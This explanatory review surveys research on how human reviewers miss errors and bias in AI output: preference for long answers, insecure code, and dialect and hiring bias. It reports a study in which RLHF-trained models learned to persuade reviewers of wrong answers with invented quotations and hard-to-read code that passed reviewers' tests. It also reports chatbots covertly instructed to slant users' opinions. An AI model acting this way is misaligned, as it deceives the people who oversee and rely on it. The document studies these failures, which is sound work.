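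The voters may have been right to favor longer, formatted answers, since a longer answer may be more complete and bold text can make an answer easier to use. If style had merely distorted the votes, removing its influence should have brought the ranking closer to independent tests of ability, but comparisons did not show that it did. The data also cannot fully separate the effects of length and formatting, because long answers usually contain more lists and bold text.

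Other recent work also links longer answers to human preference, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several sets of preference data in which people tended to choose the longer answer, and models trained on those choices learned to treat length as a sign of quality. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

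*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows why it is hard to tell a preference for length from a preference for quality. The researchers generated answers at several levels of quality, and in 99.3% of the pairs shown to people, the better answer was also the longer one. People chose the better answer in 66.9% of their judgments. They cannot have chosen purely by length, since that would have given them an almost perfect score, but the result does not show how many of their correct choices were due to length. The researchers later rewrote answers to reverse which was longer and had 12 annotators judge pairs again, but they warn that rewriting an answer to a target length may also change its quality.

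*Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of making a judge's training less sensitive to answer length also made the judge worse at predicting people's preferences overall. Its failure rate more than doubled on requests where people preferred the longer answer.

A voter can be right to prefer a long answer and still overlook an error in it. The vote then rewards the whole answer, including the error.

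### Does training on ratings make errors more convincing?

If reviewers approve whatever looks right, a model trained on their ratings could learn to give answers that look right but aren't. Wen and colleagues tested this with two small models. One chose between two possible answers to questions about long passages and wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote programs.

They trained the reading model in two ways. In one, the reward came from a second model trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. In the other, the second model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a second model for programming, so the programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest automatic tests for the problem. This imitated the reviewers in a trial run, who wrote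 an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. They had tried out 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dropped those who were careless or simply agreed with the model. Reviewers had three minutes for a reading answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Each task had 250 questions.

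| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column gives the miss rate (the paper's "false positive rate"). Wen and colleagues calculated it from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so reviewers judged errors on the same questions each time. In all three cases, reviewers approved more answers after training, but the models barely improved at the tasks. In the first case, reviewers' verdicts became less accurate than chance.

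Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the result. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the training, so the result did not come from a few gullible reviewers. Reviewers also put in at least as much effort as before. They still used the full three minutes on the reading answers, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

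Training changed how the reading model argued for wrong answers. Before training, its arguments were often irrelevant, or started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards they were more consistent and included more evidence, some of it invented. For a passage about open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, the model backed a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and a reviewer agreed with it because of the statistics.

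The programming model began to write tangled code that was hard to follow, so reviewers relied more on running tests. One of its programs passed all four tests that a reviewer wrote, and the reviewer was 100% confident that it was correct, but the program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

The three-minute limit explains part of the high miss rate on the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 3,750 words. At a typical 240 words a minute, a reviewer could read less than a fifth of a passage in that time, even if they skipped the model's argument. Many reviewers probably never saw the sentence that proved the answer wrong, and the argument may have mainly persuaded them that they did not need to look further. The programs are a better test of whether reviewers miss faults in what they have read, because ten minutes is enough to read a short program.

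### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training in this experiment was so unusual that we can learn little from it about ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found two serious problems in the reading task.

First, the model that gave out rewards saw only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. Without the story, it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true. Second, the model being trained saw only the opening of each story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories used in training did not contain enough information to settle the question. A model trained this way can learn to argue persuasively even though it can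 seldom learn which answer is right.

They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. They also revised the instructions for the model that assigned the rewards. With these changes, training raised accuracy to more than 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

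The missing text may not have been the only cause of the original result. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, although it stayed close to guessing. The newer model or the new instructions may therefore have removed part of the problem. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training with the other reading reward or with the programs, and they did not repeat the study with human reviewers. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not test whether this made errors harder to see.

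Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They argued that real reviewers cannot check a long article in a limited time, so a reward model that is not given the article imitates their situation. They still consider the deception unintended, because they did not tell the models to deceive anyone, did not train them on examples of deception and did not explicitly reward it. They also said that shortening texts is common in training, because many organizations cannot afford to train on long ones, but accepted that people may disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

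The reply is a better defense of the reward than of the shortened stories. Some raters do skip the source and judge an argument by how it sounds, and a reward model that never sees the story is an extreme version of them. But a reviewer's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer. Developers who want a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document, and a model that can find the right answer can do much better by giving it than by bluffing.

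The human results hold despite the dispute. Even before the training, reviewers who were paid to be accurate approved 30% to 47% of the wrong answers, which no fault in the training code can explain. They approved more of the wrong answers from the trained models, which shows that people can miss more errors when a model presents them better, however it learned to do so. It is still disputed whether ordinary RLHF causes such a rise, and how large it would be. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback, but they think the experiment greatly exaggerates the effect. To settle the question, researchers would have to show human reviewers wrong answers from models before and after training with the full stories.

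## Security flaws and bugs in code

A reviewer can have a whole program on the screen and still miss a flaw that appears only when the program receives an unusual input. To find it, the reviewer has to know what kind of weakness to look for, think of an input that would expose it, and trace what the program would do with that input.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) set a short task of this kind in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* The program has to open a file for a user, but only if the file is in a folder called "/safedir". McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, print a solution by ChatGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. In simplified form, it has five lines:

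```
1  def get_file(path):
2      full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
3      if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
4          raise PermissionError("Access denied")
5      return open(full_path)
```

Line 1 names the program and its input, "path", which is the address of the file the user wants. Line 2 writes out the full address from the top of the disk and removes any detours. Two dots in an address mean "go up one folder", so a user might try to leave the safe folder with "/safedir/../private/pay.txt". Line 2 turns that into "/private/pay.txt". Line 3 checks whether the full address starts with "/safedir". If it doesn't, line 4 stops the program with an error. Otherwise, line 5 opens the file.

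| Address the user enters | Address after line 2 | Starts with "/safedir"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | /safedir/report.txt | Yes | Opens, correctly |
| /private/pay.txt | /private/pay.txt | No | Refuses, correctly |
| /safedir/../private/pay.txt | /private/pay.txt | No | Refuses, correctly |
| /safedir-old/pay.txt | /safedir-old/pay.txt | Yes | Opens, wrongly |
| /safedir/link (points to /private/pay.txt) | /safedir/link | Yes | Opens, wrongly |

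A careful reviewer would probably think of the first three addresses, and the program handles them correctly. It wrongly accepts the fourth because line 3 compares characters rather than whole folder names, and "/safedir-old" starts with "/safedir". The fifth address belongs to a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. Line 2 leaves the link's address unchanged, so it passes the check, and line 5 then opens the private file.

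Two changes repair the program:

```
2      full_path = os.path.realpath(path)
3      if os.path.commonpath([full_path, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
```

The new line 3 compares whole folder names and finds the part that both addresses share. "/safedir-old/pay.txt" and "/safedir" share only the top of the disk, so the program refuses. OpenAI's critic, a model trained to find faults in other models' answers, suggested this change. It would not stop the symbolic link, so the new line 2 follows links to the real file before the check.

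The reviewer can see the whole flawed program, but a folder called "/safedir-old" and a symbolic link appear nowhere on the page, so the reviewer has to think of both.

### What unaided reviewers find

Reviewers are much more likely to notice a security flaw if it is a well-known one. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of new code for managing employees' vacations. Of these, 105 had programmed professionally for at least three years. The researchers wrote the code and planted one of two security flaws in it, chosen at random for each reviewer. Both flaws were failures to check what a user typed in.

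The first flaw was SQL injection, a textbook security flaw. The program pasted an employee's ID into a database command, so someone who typed part of a command instead of an ID could change what the database did. The second was that the program accepted any whole number as an amount, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one.

The reviewers did not know that the study was about security. The researchers told them after their first review that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

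| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked amount | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws have the same cause and the same kind of fix, so the gap probably reflects how well people know each attack. One pair of flaws can't prove this, since they also differed in other ways, such as their location in the code. The warning helped, as instructions to look for security problems did in the experiment with the leaked password. But most of the people who were shown the unchecked amount, and knew that something was wrong, still could not find it. Eight reviewers said they had mistaken another planted bug, an ordinary mishandled edge case, for the vulnerability.

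Braz and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, who hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application contained seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection, and no developer found all seven. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that they differed partly in how much evidence they needed before reporting a flaw.

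McAleese and colleagues tested people under better conditions. Their reviewers were contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training, with a median of five years' experience programming in Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run it and consult manuals. Even so, they caught far fewer planted bugs than AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors wrote short reviews with few comments. The contractors also lacked some specialist knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries (collections of ready-made code), and some of the bugs were hard to find.

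The bugs were deliberately harder to find than usual. Other contractors had planted them in ChatGPT's code, with instructions to make them subtle enough that an AI critic would miss them at least one time in three. So the contractors reviewing the code probably catch a larger share of ordinary bugs in ChatGPT's code.

### Experience and familiarity

More years of experience do not seem to make reviewers reliably better at finding security flaws. In a statistical analysis of the first review, Braz and colleagues found no significant link between years of professional programming and finding the flaw. Edmundson and colleagues also found that more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. In the 2021 experiment, developers who reviewed code often, and those who actively thought about vulnerabilities while writing code, were more likely to find the flaw. However, the analysis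 included more than twenty factors, so about one would probably have looked significant by chance.

Knowledge of the particular flaw seems more useful than general programming experience. People who found the SQL injection mostly explained that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. In simple comparisons, reviewers who were familiar with this type of vulnerability, had taken security courses or kept up with security news also found it more often, but these links disappeared in the fuller analysis. A programmer can easily work for ten years without meeting a weakness that a student who learned about it last week may spot at once.

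General security training does not guarantee that reviewers will catch flaws either. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) reports that 17 of 21 participants, mostly graduate students with such training, submitted AI-supplied code containing both flaws the researchers had planted. Participants' programming expertise was only weakly related to how many flaws they missed.

Experience may matter more for whether people read the code at all. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers about programming with AI, and only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. The share was between 10% and 13% in every group with up to seven years of experience, 50% among those with 8 to 15 years, and 53% among those with more. All but one of the 116 had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and the more careful readers reported fewer such cases.

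These habits are self-reported, and someone who claims to read everything may also be reluctant to admit mistakes. Still, the reports fit the experiments. Experienced developers may read more of the code without being much better at recognizing an unfamiliar flaw in what they read.

### Running the code

A reviewer who runs a program no longer has to work out in their head what it does. But running it only shows what happens with the inputs the reviewer tries. If a share p of all possible inputs triggers a fault, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen inputs reveals it is

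chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one input in 10,000 triggers a fault, ten random inputs have a 0.1% chance of exposing it, and 10,000 have a 63% chance. People do not choose inputs at random, though. Someone who knows the weakness in the file program can try "/safedir-old" straight away, but others will probably try ordinary addresses, see the right results and become more confident in the flawed code.

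McAleese and colleagues describe a planted bug that a reviewer could miss even after testing the code. The program was supposed to create several empty lists, but it created one list and referred to it several times. If a reviewer asks for three lists, the screen shows three empty lists, as it should. The fault appears only when the reviewer adds an item to one list and it turns up in all three.

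Too little testing may also explain why people accept wrong suggestions from an AI. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) compared people using an editor that continuously displayed the values a program was computing with people using an ordinary editor. On one task, three people, all using the ordinary editor, accepted a suggestion that was mostly correct but had a bug. None of them had looked at enough of the program's behavior. One had not run the code at all, and another had relied on its comments. With so few people, the difference between the two editors could be due to chance.

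In the study by Perry and colleagues, some people who used an AI assistant tested their code and still submitted insecure programs. One asked for a program that writes numbers with commas. Their tests missed that the program set aside too little memory for the text and could miscalculate extreme numbers. Another received a program for signing messages, fixed an error that stopped it from running, wrote tests and submitted it when it passed. The tests checked only whether the program worked, so they missed that it was insecure. The student reviewers in the study by Wen and colleagues had a similar problem when they relied on a few simple tests.

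Professional tests also miss bugs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined fixes that AI had written for real software problems and that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The researchers inspected 77 suspicious fixes and identified 22 as wrong. The software developers' own tests, even if all of them had been run, would have missed 11 of those 22. The researchers could not decide whether another 51 fixes were right, even though they could read and run the code.

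Reading code and running it can each catch errors that the other misses. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers judged 189 software fixes, with five developers judging each fix. All five agreed on only 62% of the fixes. Automatically generated tests, which compared how different versions of a program behaved, then exposed errors in several fixes that people had accepted.

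People can often fix a bug once a test has exposed it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 beginners on a programming course. When an AI assistant wrote a correct program for a student, the researchers' system usually replaced it with a version with a small bug. Students saw which test the program failed. They often repaired these bugs by editing the code directly, and they succeeded on the next attempt more often than when the program was wrong because of their own request. The experiment does not show how many would have noticed the bugs without the failed test.

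### Programmers who use an AI assistant

Programmers who use an AI assistant review its suggestions all day, usually without thinking of it as review. Perry and colleagues compared 33 people who had Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, with 14 who had no AI assistant. Most participants were students, and all could use the internet. They had up to two hours for a set of security-related tasks, five of which the researchers analyzed.

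| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Opening files only from "/safedir" | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Writing numbers with commas | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. On the file task, one participant told the assistant not to open files outside "/safedir", then accepted its program, which only checked whether the file path started with "/safedir".

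The groups were small. On the file task, 12% and 29% each represent four people. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the odds of a secure solution were about half as high with the assistant, but the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the adjusted analysis, no single task showed a significant difference after they corrected for testing several.

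On every task, people with the assistant also felt surer, on average, that their solutions were secure than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to write the least secure code. On the file task, assistant users with insecure solutions rated its ability to write secure code 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 among those with secure solutions. Distrust may have made people check more carefully, but people who already knew about the weakness would also have had a reason to distrust the assistant.

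Other experiments found smaller effects or none. A few months earlier, in *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had given students two weeks to write a shopping-list program, randomly assigning them to work with or without a weaker version of Codex. Of these students, 58 submitted code. Those with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. In their programs, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves and 36% were in accepted suggestions. One can't tell which source was more prone to bugs without knowing how much of the code came from suggestions.

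In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) set out to replicate both studies with different tasks. Twenty-five people, mostly graduate students, solved one problem with GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, and one without. On the easier problem, the median security score was 82 out of 100 either way. On the harder one, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without. Neither result was statistically significant, so the apparent benefit on the harder problem is no better established than the harm Perry and colleagues reported.

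The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Sandoval's and Asare's groups used only C, a programming language in which many security bugs come from mishandling memory. Perry and colleagues had one task in C, the one with the commas, and it was the only task where people with the assistant did no worse than people without it.

The most recent of these experiments used professionals and a newer model. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 developers two tasks, one with Copilot (running on GPT-4o) and one without. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to write a program that counted a user's unread emails with the user's permission. The developers knew the researchers would check their code for security.

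None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, nobody who set up the encrypted connection made the program check that the server's certificate (its digital ID) matched the server it was contacting, so an attacker could have posed as the server. Flaws like this are especially hard to see in review because the problem is missing code, and every line the reviewer reads may be correct.

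Copilot had no significant effect on security in this experiment, but the programs written without it were so insecure that Copilot could hardly have made them much worse. It did help people produce working code. On the email task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. An assistant can therefore increase the number of insecure programs in use without making each one less secure.

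After each task, the developers rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed in only 11 of 88 cases, three with Copilot and eight without. Copilot's effect on these ratings was not significant either. It is still unclear whether assistants make people overconfident, but people overestimate the security of their code even when they write it without one.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

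The experiments by Braz's and Edmundson's groups used code written by people. A reviewer of AI-written code also has to know the weakness, think of the input and trace the result, so that part of the findings should still apply, but the detection rates may differ. Reviewers should catch a larger share of the mistakes if a model mostly makes textbook ones. If its developers have trained those away, the remaining mistakes may be more like the unchecked amount, which most reviewers missed.

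AI-generated code still contains plenty of security flaws for reviewers to find. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, tested seven popular models, and all of them produced code with vulnerabilities. Most of these vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity.

People do not seem to read code much more thoroughly when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. Other participants saw the same passages without labels. Participants looked at labeled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, and the researchers took this to mean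 that they were no more thorough.

The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many people found them. Longer looks are therefore not evidence that people found more faults, especially since radiologists often look straight at the nodules they miss.

A label can also affect which code people choose. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed participants two plausible AI-written fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities and asked which was better. Apart from correctness, participants favored fixes that came with a clear explanation, kept the program's original functions and looked easy to install. Some also appeared to switch to the other fix when the researchers attributed it to a human.

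Many faults in AI-written code get through because nobody reviews the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to popular software projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% were reviewed only by AI agents. Only 16% had a recorded review involving a person. The share that people checked is probably higher, since some project members may have read a change without leaving a comment.

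Some bugs that people let through can be found from the change itself. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected bugs from real software changes, including some discovered only after the project had accepted the change. An AI reviewer based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 caught 64% of these later-discovered bugs among its top five findings. That figure alone does not show whether a person had read the faulty lines and missed the bug or had never read them.

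## Bias that readers do not notice

Some bias escapes careful readers because the evidence for it is not in the text they are reading. A reader could notice single-output bias, such as a slanted summary, a stereotyped assumption or a one-sided choice of facts, in the text itself. Comparative bias appears only when someone compares an output with what the model wrote about another person in the same situation.

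In a hypothetical case, a manager asks a model to write reference letters for two analysts, Daniel and Laura, and gives it the same notes on both. Each analyst rebuilt the monthly sales report, trained two new colleagues and never missed a deadline.

| In the notes | Daniel's letter | Laura's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt the sales report | "He rebuilt our sales report and changed how we make decisions." | "She rebuilt our sales report, and the team finds it very useful." |
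| Trained two colleagues | "He is a natural leader." | "She is patient and always happy to help." |
| Never missed a deadline | "He delivers under pressure." | "She is reliable and hard-working." |

Both letters are favorable and fit the notes, so a reviewer who sees only one has no reason to flag it. Comparing them shows that Daniel's letter makes him sound like a future manager, while Laura's makes her sound like a dependable assistant.

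### Why one letter is not enough

Reading Laura's letter more carefully would not reveal the bias, because the bias is in how often the model writes each version. Suppose that, from identical notes, the model writes the stronger letter for 60% of men and 40% of women, while a fair model writes it for half of each. A woman then gets the weaker letter 60% of the time from the biased model and 50% of the time from the fair one. The biased model is therefore only 1.2 times as likely as the fair one to give Laura the weaker letter, so her letter is almost no evidence of bias.

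Even one pair of letters proves little, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If the model writes each letter independently, it favors the man in 36% of pairs, favors the woman in 16% and treats them alike in the rest. A fair model would favor each in 25%. In 100 pairs, the model would be expected to favor the man 36 times and the woman 16 times, and a fair model would produce a gap that wide in fewer than 1% of such tests.

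Researchers test for bias by holding a person's record constant, because ordinary letters for men and women describe people with different records. *HALF* (2025) describes a test that starts from 500 pairs of a job advertisement and a suitable candidate's résumé. Each résumé comes in seven versions, one with no sign of the candidate's identity and six that open with a phrase such as "Arab female software engineer". The model has to admit or reject each version. A single rejection would look ordinary, so a reader would need to compare decisions across the versions to see whether the opening phrase had changed the outcome.

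The method is older than language models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than identical résumés with Black-sounding names. Wilson and Caliskan later had language models screen résumés, and the models favored white-associated names in 85% of cases, according to *BiasLab* (2026).

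### Slanted text

Readers often overlook slant in the text they are reading. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. Hidden instructions steered it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side.

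Afterwards, the writers said whether the suggestions had been balanced and reasonable. Only 10% noticed an imbalance when the assistant argued for their view, compared with 30% when it argued against their view. Even in the second case, more than half called the suggestions balanced.

The assistant affected what people wrote and what they later said they believed. People who used it were an estimated two times as likely as the unaided group to argue for its side. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Haste explains only part of the effect, because people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences also moved towards the assistant's side.

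These writers had a post to finish and nobody had asked them to look for slant, so reviewers who were told to look for it would probably notice more. The experiment also had no balanced assistant, so Jakesch and colleagues could not compare the 10% and 30% hit rates with a false alarm rate, which is the share of people who would have called fair suggestions unbalanced.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) let 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk freely with a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision.

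| Average change in share of budget | Democrats with conservative chatbot | Republicans with liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

All of these changes were towards the chatbot's side and against the participants' own party, though the last change could be due to chance. Of the people who had talked to a partisan chatbot, 54% said it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias protected people from it. But the groups were small, and people may have noticed the bias because the chatbot had pushed them hard, which would hide any protection.

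The chatbots' wording helps explain why so many people missed the slant. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the budget conversations and found that the partisan chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different aspects. The conservative chatbot talked more about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one talked more about an equitable society and vulnerable residents. A reader who checks such an answer sentence by sentence may find nothing false. To see the slant, the reader has to think of what the answer left out, which would be much easier with a second answer from the opposite side.

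### Patterns across several items

People can also overlook a pattern when they can see all the items. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar, describes three experiments with 769 people. Participants saw a prototype system for recognizing facial expressions, along with pictures from its training data. In some versions, the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black. Each picture could be labeled correctly, so the bias was only in the pattern across pictures.

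Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants saw no bias, even when researchers asked directly whether the system treated every racial group equally. Participants generally became suspicious only when they saw the system make mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions but not white people's. Some may have noticed the skewed training pictures without realizing that they would lead the system to treat people unequally.

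People who miss a pattern of bias in hiring can end up repeating it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for interviews, in 1,526 usable rounds. In each round, participants saw five résumés and had four minutes to pick three. Two white candidates and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system.

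Without recommendations, participants picked more white than non-white candidates for well-paid jobs in 49% of rounds, so they showed no preference. When the system recommended only the two white candidates, the share rose to 90%. When it recommended only the two non-white candidates, the share fell to 9%. With milder bias, participants matched the system's preferences almost exactly.

Wilson and colleagues did not report how many participants noticed the bias, but they asked how good the recommendations were. People who rated them as poor still shifted towards them in some conditions. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that participants recognized severe bias to some extent, because they followed the biased recommendations only about 90% of the time. This inference is weak, since people may reject a recommendation because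 they prefer another candidate.

General trust in machine advice probably played a part, but participants also had little chance to see the pattern. A fair system that picked two of the four candidates at random would pick two from the same group one time in three, and each participant saw only one round with the most extreme bias. Because the candidates were equally qualified, each decision to follow the recommendation was defensible by itself. A manager who approves one shortlist at a time is in the same position, though the bias would be easier to see in a tally of a year's shortlists.

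### Judgments triggered by dialect

Human feedback can remove the bias that raters see and leave in place the bias that shows only when outputs are compared. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. The researchers adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects without knowing that dialect is being tested. They gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. For example, one tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner began "I am so happy". They then asked the models to judge the person who had written each tweet, without mentioning race.

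Twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated the African American English versions of texts with worse traits and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models that could take this test convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of the others. So of every 1,000 defendants who used African American English, at least 66 were convicted because of their dialect, but a reviewer reading the verdicts one at a time could not tell which ones.

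To see what training on human feedback changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which did not have this training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They scored the adjectives each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| How the researchers tested the model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | 0.2 | 1.0 |
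| Showed it African American English | −1.1 | −1.0 |

The open answers became much more favorable, while the judgments triggered by dialect barely changed. The two models may have differed in other ways too, but one would expect this result from raters who see one conversation at a time. They can mark down an insult to African Americans, but they can't tell that a model rated one writer's intelligence lower than that of a matching writer they never saw. Hofmann and colleagues add that common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

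Those models are obsolete, but later ones show the same split. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tested several models and found that training on human preferences suppressed openly stated stereotypes but had limited effect on indirect ones. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that such training teaches a model to give the unbiased answer when asked, while the biased association continues to drive its decisions.

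*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports an even sharper contrast in Meta's Llama 3 70B. After this training, the model's agreement with racist statements fell from 50% to 8%. But when asked to match "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words, it paired "black" with the unpleasant word 91% of the time, up from 64%. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time.

The 91% figure is weaker evidence about people than it seems, because the trained model apparently processed "black" and "white" as colors. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the model paired the Black name with the unpleasant word only 38.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues think the model's safeguards activate only when it detects that a question is about race, which could also explain why dialect does not activate them.

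Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the dialect test with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits, and all three generally rated the standard English versions more favorably. Most differences were small to moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time. The largest were in ratings of how articulate, coherent and sophisticated a tweet was, possibly in part because the models marked down unfamiliar spelling and grammar. The smallest were in ratings of determination, which has less to do with wording.

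Showing the models both tweets together increased the bias, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3, but not consistently in other versions of Llama. Naming the dialects often widened the gap further, so training had not removed even overt prejudice. Side-by-side comparison helps a person check a model for bias, but it can increase the bias when the model itself compares two people's writing.

There is evidence of a related problem in newer models. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, and the models did worse on the African American English versions. They included GPT-5.5, which is much more capable than the models in the earlier tests. The result is about answer quality and does not show that GPT-5.5 holds stereotypes about the people who ask. Reviewers still have to compare answers across dialects to detect the problem, because a single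 wrong answer looks like a mistake in arithmetic or logic, with no sign that dialect contributed to it.

### The reader's background and views

Readers differ in what they flag. For *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,179 people image search results that earlier researchers had identified as biased, then asked them to rate how harmful the bias was. The table gives the share who rated it at least somewhat harmful.

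| Raters | Doctors or professors, all men | Weddings or couples, all heterosexual | Babies or CEOs, all white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and gender minorities | 69% | 42% | 75% |
| Men | 45% | 24% | 56% |
| Sexual minorities | 67% | 47% | 76% |
| Heterosexual people | 57% | 28% | 62% |
| Racial minorities | 55% | 28% | 63% |
| White people | 62% | 35% | 66% |

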